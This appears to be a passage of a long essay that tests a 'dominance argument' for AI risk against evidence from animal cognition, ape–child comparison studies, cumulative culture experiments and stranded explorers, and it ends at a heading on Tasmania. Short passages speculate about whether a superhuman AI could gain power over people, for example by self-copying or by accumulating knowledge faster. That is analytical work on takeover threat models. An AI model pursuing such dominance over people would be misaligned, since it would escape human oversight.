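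The example refutes the idea that the better reasoner must win any contest, but it is less informative about contests between very unequal sides. A clever agent can also commit itself in advance or avoid contests it expects to lose. More importantly, it may be able to change the payoffs. If one side has a rifle and can win without risk of injury, it gets a payoff of 2 from fighting whatever the other side does, so its opponent no longer gains by being stubborn. People overcame leopards by changing the fight in this way rather than by reasoning better within a fair one.

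### A threshold in the usefulness of intelligence

The post's author suspects a qualitative divide between humans and other animals. This divide could be a threshold, with extra intelligence adding little power until a species crosses it and then making a decisive difference. That would explain why chimpanzees have so little power over leopards while humans have so much over both.

If what matters is accumulating knowledge, a simple model shows how small differences could produce such a threshold. Suppose that each useful discovery leads, before everyone forgets it, to an average of *R* further discoveries. If *R* is less than 1, one initial discovery eventually produces this many in total:

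$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

With *R* = 0.5 the total is 2, and with *R* = 0.8 it is 5, so a species could improve considerably in this range and gain little. At 0.99 the total is 100, and once *R* reaches 1 there is no limit. Nobody has measured *R* for any species, but the model shows how intelligence could be weakly related to power in other animals and still have an enormous effect in humans. The difference between human and ape minds could then be modest, as long as it was enough to push *R* past 1.

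It is less clear when humans crossed such a line. In a passage from *Better without AI* that one commenter quotes, David Chapman says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their technology began to accumulate significantly only a few thousand years ago. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) offers evidence of a much earlier and more gradual change. In fossils from the last four million years, extinction rates in large carnivores rose along with the brain size of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Extinctions also correlated with changes in vegetation, so the link with brain size does not prove that hominins were responsible. If they were, our ancestors gained substantial power over other large animals gradually, and long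 before farming or cities.

The threshold reading defends premise 2 of the dominance argument against the examples of the chimpanzee and the leopard, but it weakens premise 3. If intelligence brings power only at certain points, a machine could be much more intelligent than people without gaining comparable power over them. There might be a second threshold above the human level, but one threshold does not show that there is another. The post's author has seen no good reason to be, say, 90% confident that a second one exists. Evidence from other animals cannot settle the question, because they are all below the threshold that humans crossed.

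The model partly supports the commenter who thinks that AI's only advantage would be speed, since raising *R* further above 1 makes discoveries accumulate faster but doesn't cross a second threshold. AI could still dominate people if it accumulated useful knowledge much faster than they did and they could not share in the gains. After a century, a stock of techniques that grows by 1% a year is 2.7 times as large, while one that grows by 5% a year is about 130 times as large.

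Commenters who expect a second threshold mostly point to things software can do that people cannot, such as copying itself, running indefinitely and examining its own code. None of these requires superhuman intelligence, so if one of them were decisive, an AI that reasoned no better than a person might cross the threshold.

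## Apes and human children on the same tests

If a small mental advantage was enough to start people accumulating knowledge, human and ape minds might not differ much before that knowledge takes effect. Psychologists have looked for the difference by giving apes and small children the same tests. In the best-known attempt, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two explanations of human intelligence. The first is that larger brains make humans better at all kinds of thinking, so that they remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. If so, children should outdo apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. The second, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, predicts that at some age before school, children will be no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with others.

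The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Everyone attempted the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward while the experimenter moved the cups, choosing the larger of two quantities, or pulling in a reward with a stick. Six were social, such as learning a trick from a demonstration, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. These were the percentages of correct responses:

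| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All physical tests | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Others' goals and perceptions | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| All social tests | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported the cultural hypothesis and gave no support to the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. The averages fit that conclusion, but the individual tasks fit it less well. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks. When the experimenter shook two cups and only one rattled, children found the reward 85% of the time and chimpanzees 61%. Chimpanzees caught up on the causality average because of the stick task, a single trial that 74% of them passed, against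 23% of the children. Without that task, the children would lead by about 80% to 63% on causality and by about five points on the physical tests as a whole. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be closer to reasoning than to a talent for culture.

The social average also depends heavily on one task, social learning, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. In each of its three trials, a person showed how to get a reward out of a tube. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), who later gave the same tests to monkeys in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, scored a success only when the animal used the demonstrator's method. An ape that got the food out in its own way would fail by that standard. Without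 this task, the children's social lead falls from 38 points to 20. The headline result therefore largely reflects how readily children copy, though copying is the very ability that matters under the cultural hypothesis.

### Whether the tests were fair to apes

Several primatologists objected that the social tests put apes at a disadvantage. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) pointed out in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that humans tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children also sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. Apes copy other apes quite well, and groups of wild chimpanzees have their own traditions.

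Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these problems would have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tests too, so only the experimenter's species could explain a gap that appeared mainly on the social tests. They doubted this explanation because the children were shyer of strangers and new objects than the apes were, and the one earlier study to compare human with ape demonstrators had found no difference. Tomasello and Call (2008) added that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones.

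This answers the concern about the experimenter well, but the one about the participants' earlier lives less well. A child who has spent two years among people who point at things has had a lot of practice for a test about pointing, and much less for one about rattling cups. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, compare the problem to early intelligence tests in the US Army. Recent immigrants did worse on those tests than longer-term residents, and a psychologist blamed their ancestry instead of their unfamiliarity with English and American customs. Leavens and colleagues also object that researchers test apes in cages and children outside them. This applies less here, because Herrmann and colleagues put a barrier in front of both. Haun (2016) notes that the children imitated more even with the barrier.

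Apes that people raised in a setting full of human communication provide better evidence about upbringing. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, found that these apes did better than apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory conditions, especially at communication. Their scores were very similar to those Herrmann and colleagues had reported for the children. This makes it hard to treat the whole gap at age two and a half as innate. It weakens the idea that humans owe their power to culture less, because the apes improved by joining a culture that people had built, and no ape community has produced a comparable one.

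The 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 baboons that Schmitt and colleagues tested scored much like the apes, although a long-tailed macaque's brain weighs less than a fifth as much as a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees did better than both species on causality, but mainly because no monkey solved the stick task. The macaques beat the chimpanzees on the tests of others' goals and perceptions. Monkeys may be about as intelligent as apes. If they aren't, these tests missed the difference, and they could also have missed a difference in general intelligence between chimpanzees and humans. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that some tasks may have been too hard to separate the species and others too easy.

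It is also unclear whether "social intelligence" is a single ability in apes. According to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, researchers found no correlation between apes' scores on different social tasks, although an ape's group, upbringing and past experience of research predicted how well it did. An average over six such tasks may therefore not measure any one ability.

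### Why equal scores at two and a half are not equal ability

The tests compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much older. The youngest chimpanzee was three and the oldest 21. A chimpanzee's brain is close to its full size by about five, while a human brain goes on maturing into adulthood. Toddlers and chimpanzees could therefore get equal scores on perfectly fair tests even if adult humans were far better reasoners than adult chimpanzees.

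Wobber et al. (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, gave 14 tasks to children, chimpanzees and bonobos at the same ages, from about two to four years old, and followed 44 young apes for three years. At two, children and apes did about equally well on the physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, while the apes still performed at the level of two-year-olds. On the social tasks, the children already led at two, and their lead grew.

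The cultural hypothesis predicts this, because children who learn well from others should use that skill to get better at everything else. But we would also expect it if human reasoning simply takes longer to develop. Between the ages of two and four, a child's brain matures, and the child also hears two more years of talk and explanation. Separating the effects of maturation and culture would require raising healthy children without a culture, which would be unethical.

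Children who grew up in extreme isolation or neglect, including the feral children that Chollet cited, can't show what a human brain would achieve without inherited knowledge, because they also went without affection and stimulation, and often without enough food. Genie, a girl in California whose father kept her shut in a room until she was 13, learned many words after her rescue in 1970 but never mastered ordinary grammar. British researchers who followed children adopted from Romanian orphanages found that most of those who left before six months of age caught up, while many who stayed longer had lasting difficulties. Deprivation harms apes too. The review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes chimpanzees that spent their first two years in impoverished conditions and later did worse on a test of flexible learning than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, although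 all of them had lived in the same place for the previous six years.

Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until new schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s. They created one, and younger pupils then made its grammar more complex. These children had families and schools, so they did not grow up without culture, but they were not copying an existing language, and no group of apes has done anything like it.

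### Memory and brain size

Chimpanzees briefly seemed to be better than humans at a basic mental skill. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu touched the squares in the right order about 80% of the time, while university students managed about 40%.

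But Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people could match him after practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two people who did better than him. So the result isn't evidence that chimpanzees have superior working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. It does suggest that the human advantage in this kind of memory is small enough for a difference in practice to hide. That fits the review by Seed (2010), who writes that other primates already have the most basic cognitive skills that humans use, and that the differences likely lie in more complex reasoning about causes, time, other minds and relations between things.

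Neuron counts give some reason to expect such differences. The human cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of our planning and reasoning, has about 16 billion neurons, compared with six or seven billion in a chimpanzee's. The extra neurons use a lot of energy, so it would be strange if they did nothing for individual thought. But much of their benefit could come from learning and storing what other people know, and neuron counts don't show how much.

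Comparisons with more distant species are even harder to interpret. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice as many as humans, though researchers used a different counting method. If neuron counts measured intelligence directly, either animal might be more intelligent than people. Brain size is a poor predictor of dominance even among humans' closest relatives, since Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours.

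### Copying that looks stupid

The clearest difference in how apes and children learn is that children tend to copy the method they are shown, even when it is inefficient. Katherine Nagell, Raquel Olguin and Michael Tomasello (1993) gave chimpanzees and two-year-olds a rake and put a reward out of reach. Some of them watched a person use the rake efficiently, and others watched a person use it inefficiently. The children mostly copied the method they saw. The chimpanzees used the same methods whichever demonstration they had seen, so after the inefficient one they got the reward more often than the children did.

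In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, with some useless actions included in the demonstration. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless actions too. When it was transparent, so that they could see that these actions did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out. The children copied the useless actions with both boxes, which psychologists call over-imitation.

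Tomasello (2018) recalls that his group first concluded that children imitate, copying what a person does, while chimpanzees emulate, reproducing only the result. He softened this conclusion after later experiments, because chimpanzees can copy actions when they have no better information, as they did with Horner and Whiten's opaque box. Children still differ in that they copy actions even when they have better information.

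Over-imitation wastes effort with a rake or a transparent box, but it is useful when a technique is causally opaque, meaning its users don't know why it works. A learner who drops every step that seems pointless will sometimes drop one that matters. Faithful copying also makes a skill more likely to pass correctly from one individual to the next (transmission fidelity), and improvements can only build up if people keep the earlier ones.

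Copying makes children good at acquiring culture, but it can also make them worse at solving the problem in front of them. In *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, Whiten (2017) notes that some supporters of the cultural intelligence hypothesis think learning from others encourages the evolution of general intelligence, but that an animal that can copy has less need to work things out. Culture could therefore have either made individual humans better reasoners or reduced their need to reason.

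### What language adds

The ape language projects of the 1960s to 1990s came close to testing what happens when an ape gets a human upbringing. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky about 125 signs. Nim combined signs, but his combinations did not become steadily longer and more structured the way a child's sentences do. His longest combination had 16 signs, only five of them different, and he used them mostly to ask for an orange. When Terrace reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim was often repeating what his teachers had just signed.

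Kanzi, a bonobo, did much better at understanding. As an infant, he learned to use a keyboard of symbols while researchers were trying to teach it to his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) later gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them so odd that he had probably never heard them before. He carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But his own messages remained short, and nearly all of them were requests. The girl grew up to speak like any other adult, which no ape has done.

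I think this is the best evidence in the comparison for a large difference between individual humans and apes. Kanzi heard English every day from infancy, so a lack of exposure doesn't explain why he never produced much grammar. Even if human power comes from culture, a difference in minds must still explain why children can absorb so much more of it than an ape in the same house.

Language also improves teaching, as Thomas Morgan and colleagues showed in a 2015 experiment on making sharp-edged stone flakes, one of the oldest known human technologies. They assigned 184 people to one of five ways of learning. Some had only finished flakes to study, and others could watch someone at work. The other three groups had a teacher. In the first, the teacher could slow down and adjust the learner's grip. In the second, the teacher could also gesture, and in the third, the teacher could also speak.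 Each learner then passed the skill on to the next person in a chain. People who watched someone at work did little better than those who studied the flakes. People with a teacher did better, and those whose teacher could speak did best.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much early humans needed speech. The participants had talked all their lives and had only a short time to learn, while an early human could have watched a skilled toolmaker for years. But the experiment shows that words help even with a skill that seems mostly manual. They should matter more for knowledge that nobody can demonstrate on the spot, such as where to find water in a drought.

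### Chimpanzees and bumblebees

Two experiments published in 2024 gave evidence against the view, held by many researchers until recently, that only humans have cumulative culture. In one, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts only if an animal pulled out a drawer, held it open, put in a ball and pushed the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees solved it in three months. The team then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to do it.

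Alice Bridges and colleagues found much the same in bumblebees. To get sugar water from a box, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which brought no reward, and then push a red one. Untrained colonies failed even with many days of access to the box. The researchers could train bees to do it only by temporarily rewarding the first step. When other bees foraged alongside these trained bees, five out of 15 learned the full sequence without the extra reward.

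So an animal with a tiny brain can learn a skill from others that it apparently could not invent. In both experiments, though, people designed the skill and trained the first animal to use it. The experiments show that chimpanzees and bees can pass on such skills, but cumulative culture also requires improving them. A third study from 2024, by Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues, bears more directly on improvement. It found that wild chimpanzee populations with genetic signs of past contact were more likely to share the most complex kinds of tool use, which suggests that migrants carried techniques between groups and that some of these techniques built on simpler ones.

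Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman replied in 2024 that animal culture can accumulate but soon stops doing so. They think human culture is special because it is open-ended: each improvement keeps making others possible. Chimpanzees may add a second tool to a first, but they have not kept adding for thousands of generations. This matches the threshold model with *R* below 1. Morgan and Feldman suggest that the way animals think may limit their culture, because people can plan long sequences of steps with goals inside other goals. If they are right, culture became open-ended because individual minds could handle more complicated ideas.

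### What is left to individual intelligence

The opposite position is that individual minds explain rather little. In *What makes us smart?*, Henrich (2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, not from innate brainpower. In 2019, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, distinguished the raw ability to innovate from the ability to absorb what others already know. He argued that if humans dominate because they are good at absorbing knowledge, we have no particular reason to expect them to be the best at innovating, and some other animal may be better. He pointed out that tests designed by humans can't easily rule this out, because many rely on language and people tend to test what they are good at.

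Barnett is right that dominance alone does not prove that humans are the best innovators. But his suggestion that some other animal may be better assumes that the ability to innovate is largely independent of the ability to learn from others, which critics of his argument doubted. Understanding an explanation takes much of the same reasoning as finding the answer yourself. His examples have also held up badly. He first cited chimpanzees' working memory, then withdrew his confidence in it when a reader pointed to the results with practised humans. He also cited species that have more neurons than humans, but humans rank near the top for neurons in both the whole brain and the forebrain, which would be surprising if they were mediocre thinkers who relied on accumulated knowledge.

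Raw ability is also hard to isolate, because a person who invents something normally uses concepts and habits of thought that other people taught them. Comparing a human who had learned nothing from anyone with a bear raised by bears would be unfair, since the human would have been severely deprived in childhood. One critic suggested instead comparing how well individuals innovate without help on the task, while letting them use what they have already learned. Adult humans would almost certainly outperform every other species on that measure, but they would be drawing on everything their culture had given them.

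It seems most likely that individual humans are the best general reasoners among animals, though nobody has measured by how much. Their advantage appears earliest and most clearly in learning from others, and it includes a capacity for language that apes lack even when humans raise them. This justifies keeping a mental difference in premise 2 of the dominance argument, but it doesn't show that reasoning ability would have given humans control over other species without a culture to supply most of what they reason with.

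## Explorers who starved where local people lived well

Nobody can test what adults would achieve with no culture at all, but some stranded European explorers lacked the cultural knowledge they most needed. They had ordinary human brains, good equipment and every reason to try hard, and they were in places where local people were raising families. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) call this "the lost European explorer experiment" in *The cultural niche*. They use it to argue that humans spread across the world mainly because they learn from one another, and that individual intelligence could not have done it.

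### Three expeditions

In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. He was an experienced Arctic traveller, and his expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in September 1846. By April 1848 Franklin and 23 others were dead, and the remaining 105 men abandoned the ships and tried to walk to safety. None survived. In *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd attributes the 129 deaths mainly to starvation and scurvy. Lead from the tinned food may have made things worse, though later studies of the men's bones cast doubt on this.

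Inuit have lived in the region for at least 700 years. The island's main harbour is called Uqsuqtuuq, which means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived at the island with six companions and stayed for two winters. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, who taught his crew to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. All seven men were alive when they sailed on in 1905 to complete the first voyage through the passage.

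In December 1860 Robert Burke, William Wills, John King and Charles Gray left their base at Cooper's Creek, in the Australian interior, to walk to the north coast and back. Henrich and McElreath report in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* that they carried twelve weeks of food and took eight weeks to reach the coast. They ate their pack animals on the way back, and Gray died. The other three reached the base in April 1861, a few hours after their support party had given up and left.

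Burke, Wills and King tried to live off the land but could not trap birds or rats, or catch fish in the creek they were following. The local Yantruwanta gave them fish. The explorers also copied the Yantruwanta by making bread from nardoo, a fern with hard, seed-like spore cases. They ate what seemed like plenty of it but kept getting weaker. Nardoo is toxic unless prepared properly, and in 1994 John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed that the explorers were harmed by an enzyme in it that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died in mid-1861. The Yantruwanta took King in, and a search party found him alive that September.

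Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, adds a case from the tropics. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain ignored the advice of the indigenous Cuna and led a party of 27 into the forest of the Darien, in Panama, to scout a canal route. When the party's fishhook broke, the men could not make another, and they did not know how to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used. They split up and tried to signal to each other with gunshots, but nobody heard them. The Cuna used drums, because low notes carry further through forest. The men poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died of starvation or poisoning. A British survey team, which had Cuna guides and canoes, rescued the other 21.

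### What a newcomer would have to know

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being marooned on King William Island in November, where winter temperatures average −25 to −35 °C. To catch a seal there, a hunter finds one of its breathing holes under the snow and smells it to check that the seal still uses it. He probes the hole with a curved piece of antler to learn its shape, covers most of it again, and leaves a bit of down over the gap. He stands motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, and strikes when the down moves. He also needs a harpoon with a detachable head, clothes warm enough to stand still in, and a lamp that burns seal fat, because there are no trees.

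The explorers were as intelligent as the Inuit, and their lives depended on learning what the Inuit knew. They did not learn it in time, so Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough to survive there. They also cite small, isolated populations that lost useful tools and could not reinvent them.

The word "alone" matters because their main opponents don't believe that intelligence works alone either. In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends the view that humans succeed by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison, armour and speed, and predators normally need many generations to evolve a way past them. People can think of a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, while their prey can respond only by evolving. This gives humans a huge advantage over every other species, including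 those they have never met.

Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, filled it with smoke from old termite nests, and blocked the other exits where smoke came out. They dug several holes without finding the animal. Then one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the noise at the surface. He laid the vine on the ground to mark the distance, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this know-how and improvised the rest.

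Franklin's death is consistent with this position. Pinker would expect a newcomer to struggle, since he says that the Inuit owe their life in the Arctic mostly to parkas, kayaks, igloos and harpoons, and he cites data showing that male hunter-gatherers eat more than they produce until they are 18. The two sides disagree about how the know-how came to exist. Pinker thinks people design a technique because they see how it would work, while Boyd and colleagues think techniques mostly improve through small changes, lucky accidents and copying whoever does best.

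Boyd and colleagues' own example of this process fits both accounts. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down his paddle to aim. He first tried trailing a line behind it, which failed. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European rudders, but the plate was noisy and kept breaking. Younger hunters copied it badly and hid their version below the waterline out of embarrassment. This version worked, and people improved it over the next 50 years. The crucial step was an accident, but it happened only because Reimer had identified a problem and reasoned about how to solve it.

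### Why cheap copying is not enough

Supporters of the cognitive niche often say that culture helps because one person can work something out and everyone else can copy it with little effort. Henrich and McElreath describe a model by Alan Rogers in which this saved effort leaves the population no better off.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that the right behaviour is worth 10, and that working it out for yourself costs 2, leaving 8. In each generation there is a probability *u* = 0.1 that the environment changes and makes the old behaviour worthless. Copiers pay nothing, but they go wrong if the environment has just changed or if the person they copied was already wrong. If a fraction *p* of the population copies, the chance that a copier is right settles at

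$$s = \frac{(1-u)(1-p)}{1-(1-u)p}$$

When copiers are rare, *s* is 0.9, so they get 9 on average and copying spreads. As copying spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is out of date, so *s* falls. Copying stops spreading when *s* reaches 0.8, with five ninths of the population copying. Everyone then gets 8 on average, the same as if nobody copied.

Copying can therefore explain human success only if it does more than save effort. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people can copy only when a problem is too hard to work out themselves, add their own improvements to other people's, or imitate the most successful person around without knowing which of that person's habits matter. Only the last of these needs almost no reasoning about the problem. Rogers's result is a good objection to treating culture as just a way to avoid thinking, but it doesn't settle how much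 thinking goes into the improvements.

### Techniques that nobody understands

The cultural account is most persuasive for techniques whose users can't see why they work. Bitter manioc, for example, is a root that contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, cyanide does serious harm over time even in amounts too small to taste. A cook who skipped a step would find that the food tasted fine and that nobody fell ill that week, and would reasonably drop the step from then on. Blindly following tradition would keep the family healthy.

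Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease. When researchers asked why, Henrich reports, people said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary. Europeans adopted maize without the treatment, and pellagra became common in northern Italy and later in the American South. Joseph Goldberger traced it to diet in the 1910s and 1920s, partly by changing what people ate in orphanages and a prison. Reasoning solved the problem, but only through feeding experiments that lasted months, nearly two centuries after a Spanish doctor first described the disease.

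Bows are a less extreme case. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study of 64 skilled bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The researchers asked them how small changes to a bow would affect arrow speed or noise. The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others, and older men did no better than younger ones. Some features of their bows seemed to be based on custom rather than performance. But Jacob Harris, who led the study, also found features more likely to involve causal knowledge, and he does not think the two theories exclude each other.

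None of these findings shows what the inventors understood. Someone long ago may have known why a step worked but passed on only the step. Understanding also helps when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who learn a method without its reasons often can't adapt it when the usual materials run out.

### The wheel experiment

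In a laboratory experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it any better. French students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to turn, and setting them at unequal distances from the hub can give it a better start. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and speeds from the last two.

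Across 14 chains, the wheel's average speed on a student's last try rose from 124 metres per hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. On ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster, the first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels did not improve any faster. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other one worse.

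François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, suspected that the questions were flawed. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he points out that students could answer "no difference", which was always wrong, and that many may have picked it because they expected each answer to be right about equally often. His team rebuilt the wheel, removed that option and found that understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

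Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the knowledge test, which asked participants to choose between two wheels, rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But participants' written explanations improved over the first four generations, and better explanations went with faster wheels. The researchers conclude that the original knowledge test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare them. However, the better explanations did not come purely from individual insight, since each participant after the first had read the previous participant's explanation.

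The students in the original experiment did not search blindly either. Each chain had only 25 tries, and the device had 20,736 possible settings (12 positions on each of four spokes). Derex and colleagues noticed that students favoured sensible settings and acknowledged that this sped up the improvement. Their experiment still supports the claim that a device can improve faster than people's ability to explain it, but it does not show how far a device would improve if nobody had useful intuitions about it.

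In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue more broadly that researchers have focused on imitation and teaching and neglected technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects behave. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, present technical reasoning as an alternative to blind copying. Someone who understands a tool can correct a bad copy of it, and may even reconstruct a method from the finished object. A basket-making experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, found that people could make and improve baskets by reasoning about cause and effect, but according to the paper, reconstructing a method this way becomes implausible when the technique is opaque. Someone can see how a basket was woven by examining it, but can't tell from a piece of manioc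 bread how long the cook soaked the root.

### How fair the explorer experiment was

Boyd and colleagues say that Franklin's men had two years to learn, and *The cultural evolution of technology*, a restatement by the same three researchers, refers to "ample learning time". But the men spent most of that time on stocked ships and had no urgent need to hunt seals through the ice. By the time they did, many were probably ill. There were also 105 of them, and Knud Rasmussen counted only 259 Netsilik in 1923, spread over a much larger area, so even expert hunters might have struggled to feed so many extra people. Amundsen had help from the Netsilik, but he also had just six companions and his own stores, and he came intending to learn.

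The local people hadn't worked out how to live there in a few months either. The ancestors of the Inuit brought much of their technology with them from Alaska and adapted it over centuries. This is good evidence for the cultural account of how people came to live in the Arctic. But the explorers' failure to reproduce centuries of work in a few months is weak evidence of what they could have worked out in twenty years.

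Some of the deaths also had other causes. Scurvy weakened Franklin's men, though partly because they lacked knowledge, since the Inuit avoided it by eating fresh and raw meat. Burke's party missed its support crew by hours. By King's later account, Burke once drove the Yantruwanta away with gunfire and refused their fish. He might have lived if he had been more tactful, even without knowing more about nardoo.

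A more serious problem is that these cases are famous because people died. Alexander Selkirk, by contrast, survived alone for more than four years on an island off Chile, from 1704 to 1709. Four Russian hunters stranded on Svalbard in 1743 made spears and a bow from driftwood and scrap metal, and three were still alive when a ship found them six years later. Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiat seamstress who had grown up in a mission town and knew little about hunting, joined four men on Wrangel Island in the Arctic in 1921. Three of the men disappeared trying to cross the ice for help, and the fourth died of scurvy. Blackjack taught herself to trap foxes and shoot, and survived until a ship came in 1923.

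Each of these people started with some advantages. Selkirk had a mild climate and goats that earlier sailors had left, the Russians already hunted in the Arctic, and Blackjack could sew skins. They needed both inherited knowledge and improvisation, and nobody has counted how often castaways with both live or die. These examples are consistent with Boyd and colleagues' claim that intelligence alone is not enough, but they contradict the stronger claim that improvisation contributes little.

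Henrich makes one such stronger claim when he says humans would "surely lose" a survival contest in the Darien to monkeys from elsewhere. They might, but a monkey's gut and teeth suit a diet of raw leaves and fruit, whereas Henrich himself argues that cooking led humans to evolve smaller stomachs, shorter colons and weaker jaws. Strain's men would have had this physical disadvantage however well they reasoned.

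Learning from local people also takes intelligence. In two winters, Amundsen's crew learned skills that had taken generations to develop, which no other animal could have done with the same teachers. Burke and Wills tried to copy the Yantruwanta but learned only part of the method, so they failed at least as much at copying as at inventing.

### What a better reasoner might have inferred

The explorers and the local people had roughly equal intelligence but different knowledge. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of knowledge but cannot show how much difference intelligence makes.

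A new machine far more intelligent than people would still need information. It could not work out by pure thought which roots contain cyanide. If it had to learn from the symptoms of slow poisoning, it would have to wait as long as anyone else for them to appear, however fast it thought. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could master an unfamiliar environment as soon as someone switched it on.

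But a better reasoner could have learned more from the same observations. Wills wrote in his journal that he had a good appetite and ate nardoo with relish, but it seemed to give him no nourishment. He also knew the Yantruwanta ate it and stayed healthy. From those two facts, he could have suspected that he was preparing it wrongly, even without knowing about vitamins. Nobody knows how many such clues the explorers missed, or how many a much more intelligent mind would have found.

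General knowledge can also replace some local knowledge. A modern chemist who had never seen manioc could test it for cyanide in an afternoon, using methods that other people developed for different purposes. A machine that had learned chemistry from human writing could suggest the same test, and would start in a much better position than Franklin's men did.

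## Tasmania and the effect of population size on technology

Franklin's men had only months to learn to live off the Arctic, too little time to show what people can work out for themselves. The people of Tasmania had about 10,000 years after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Yet when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the islanders had the simplest toolkit of any people on record. In the 1970s the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that they no longer had some of their ancestors' technologies and practices. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) attributes this to a fall in the number of people who could learn from one another. He assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

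### What Tasmanians may have lost

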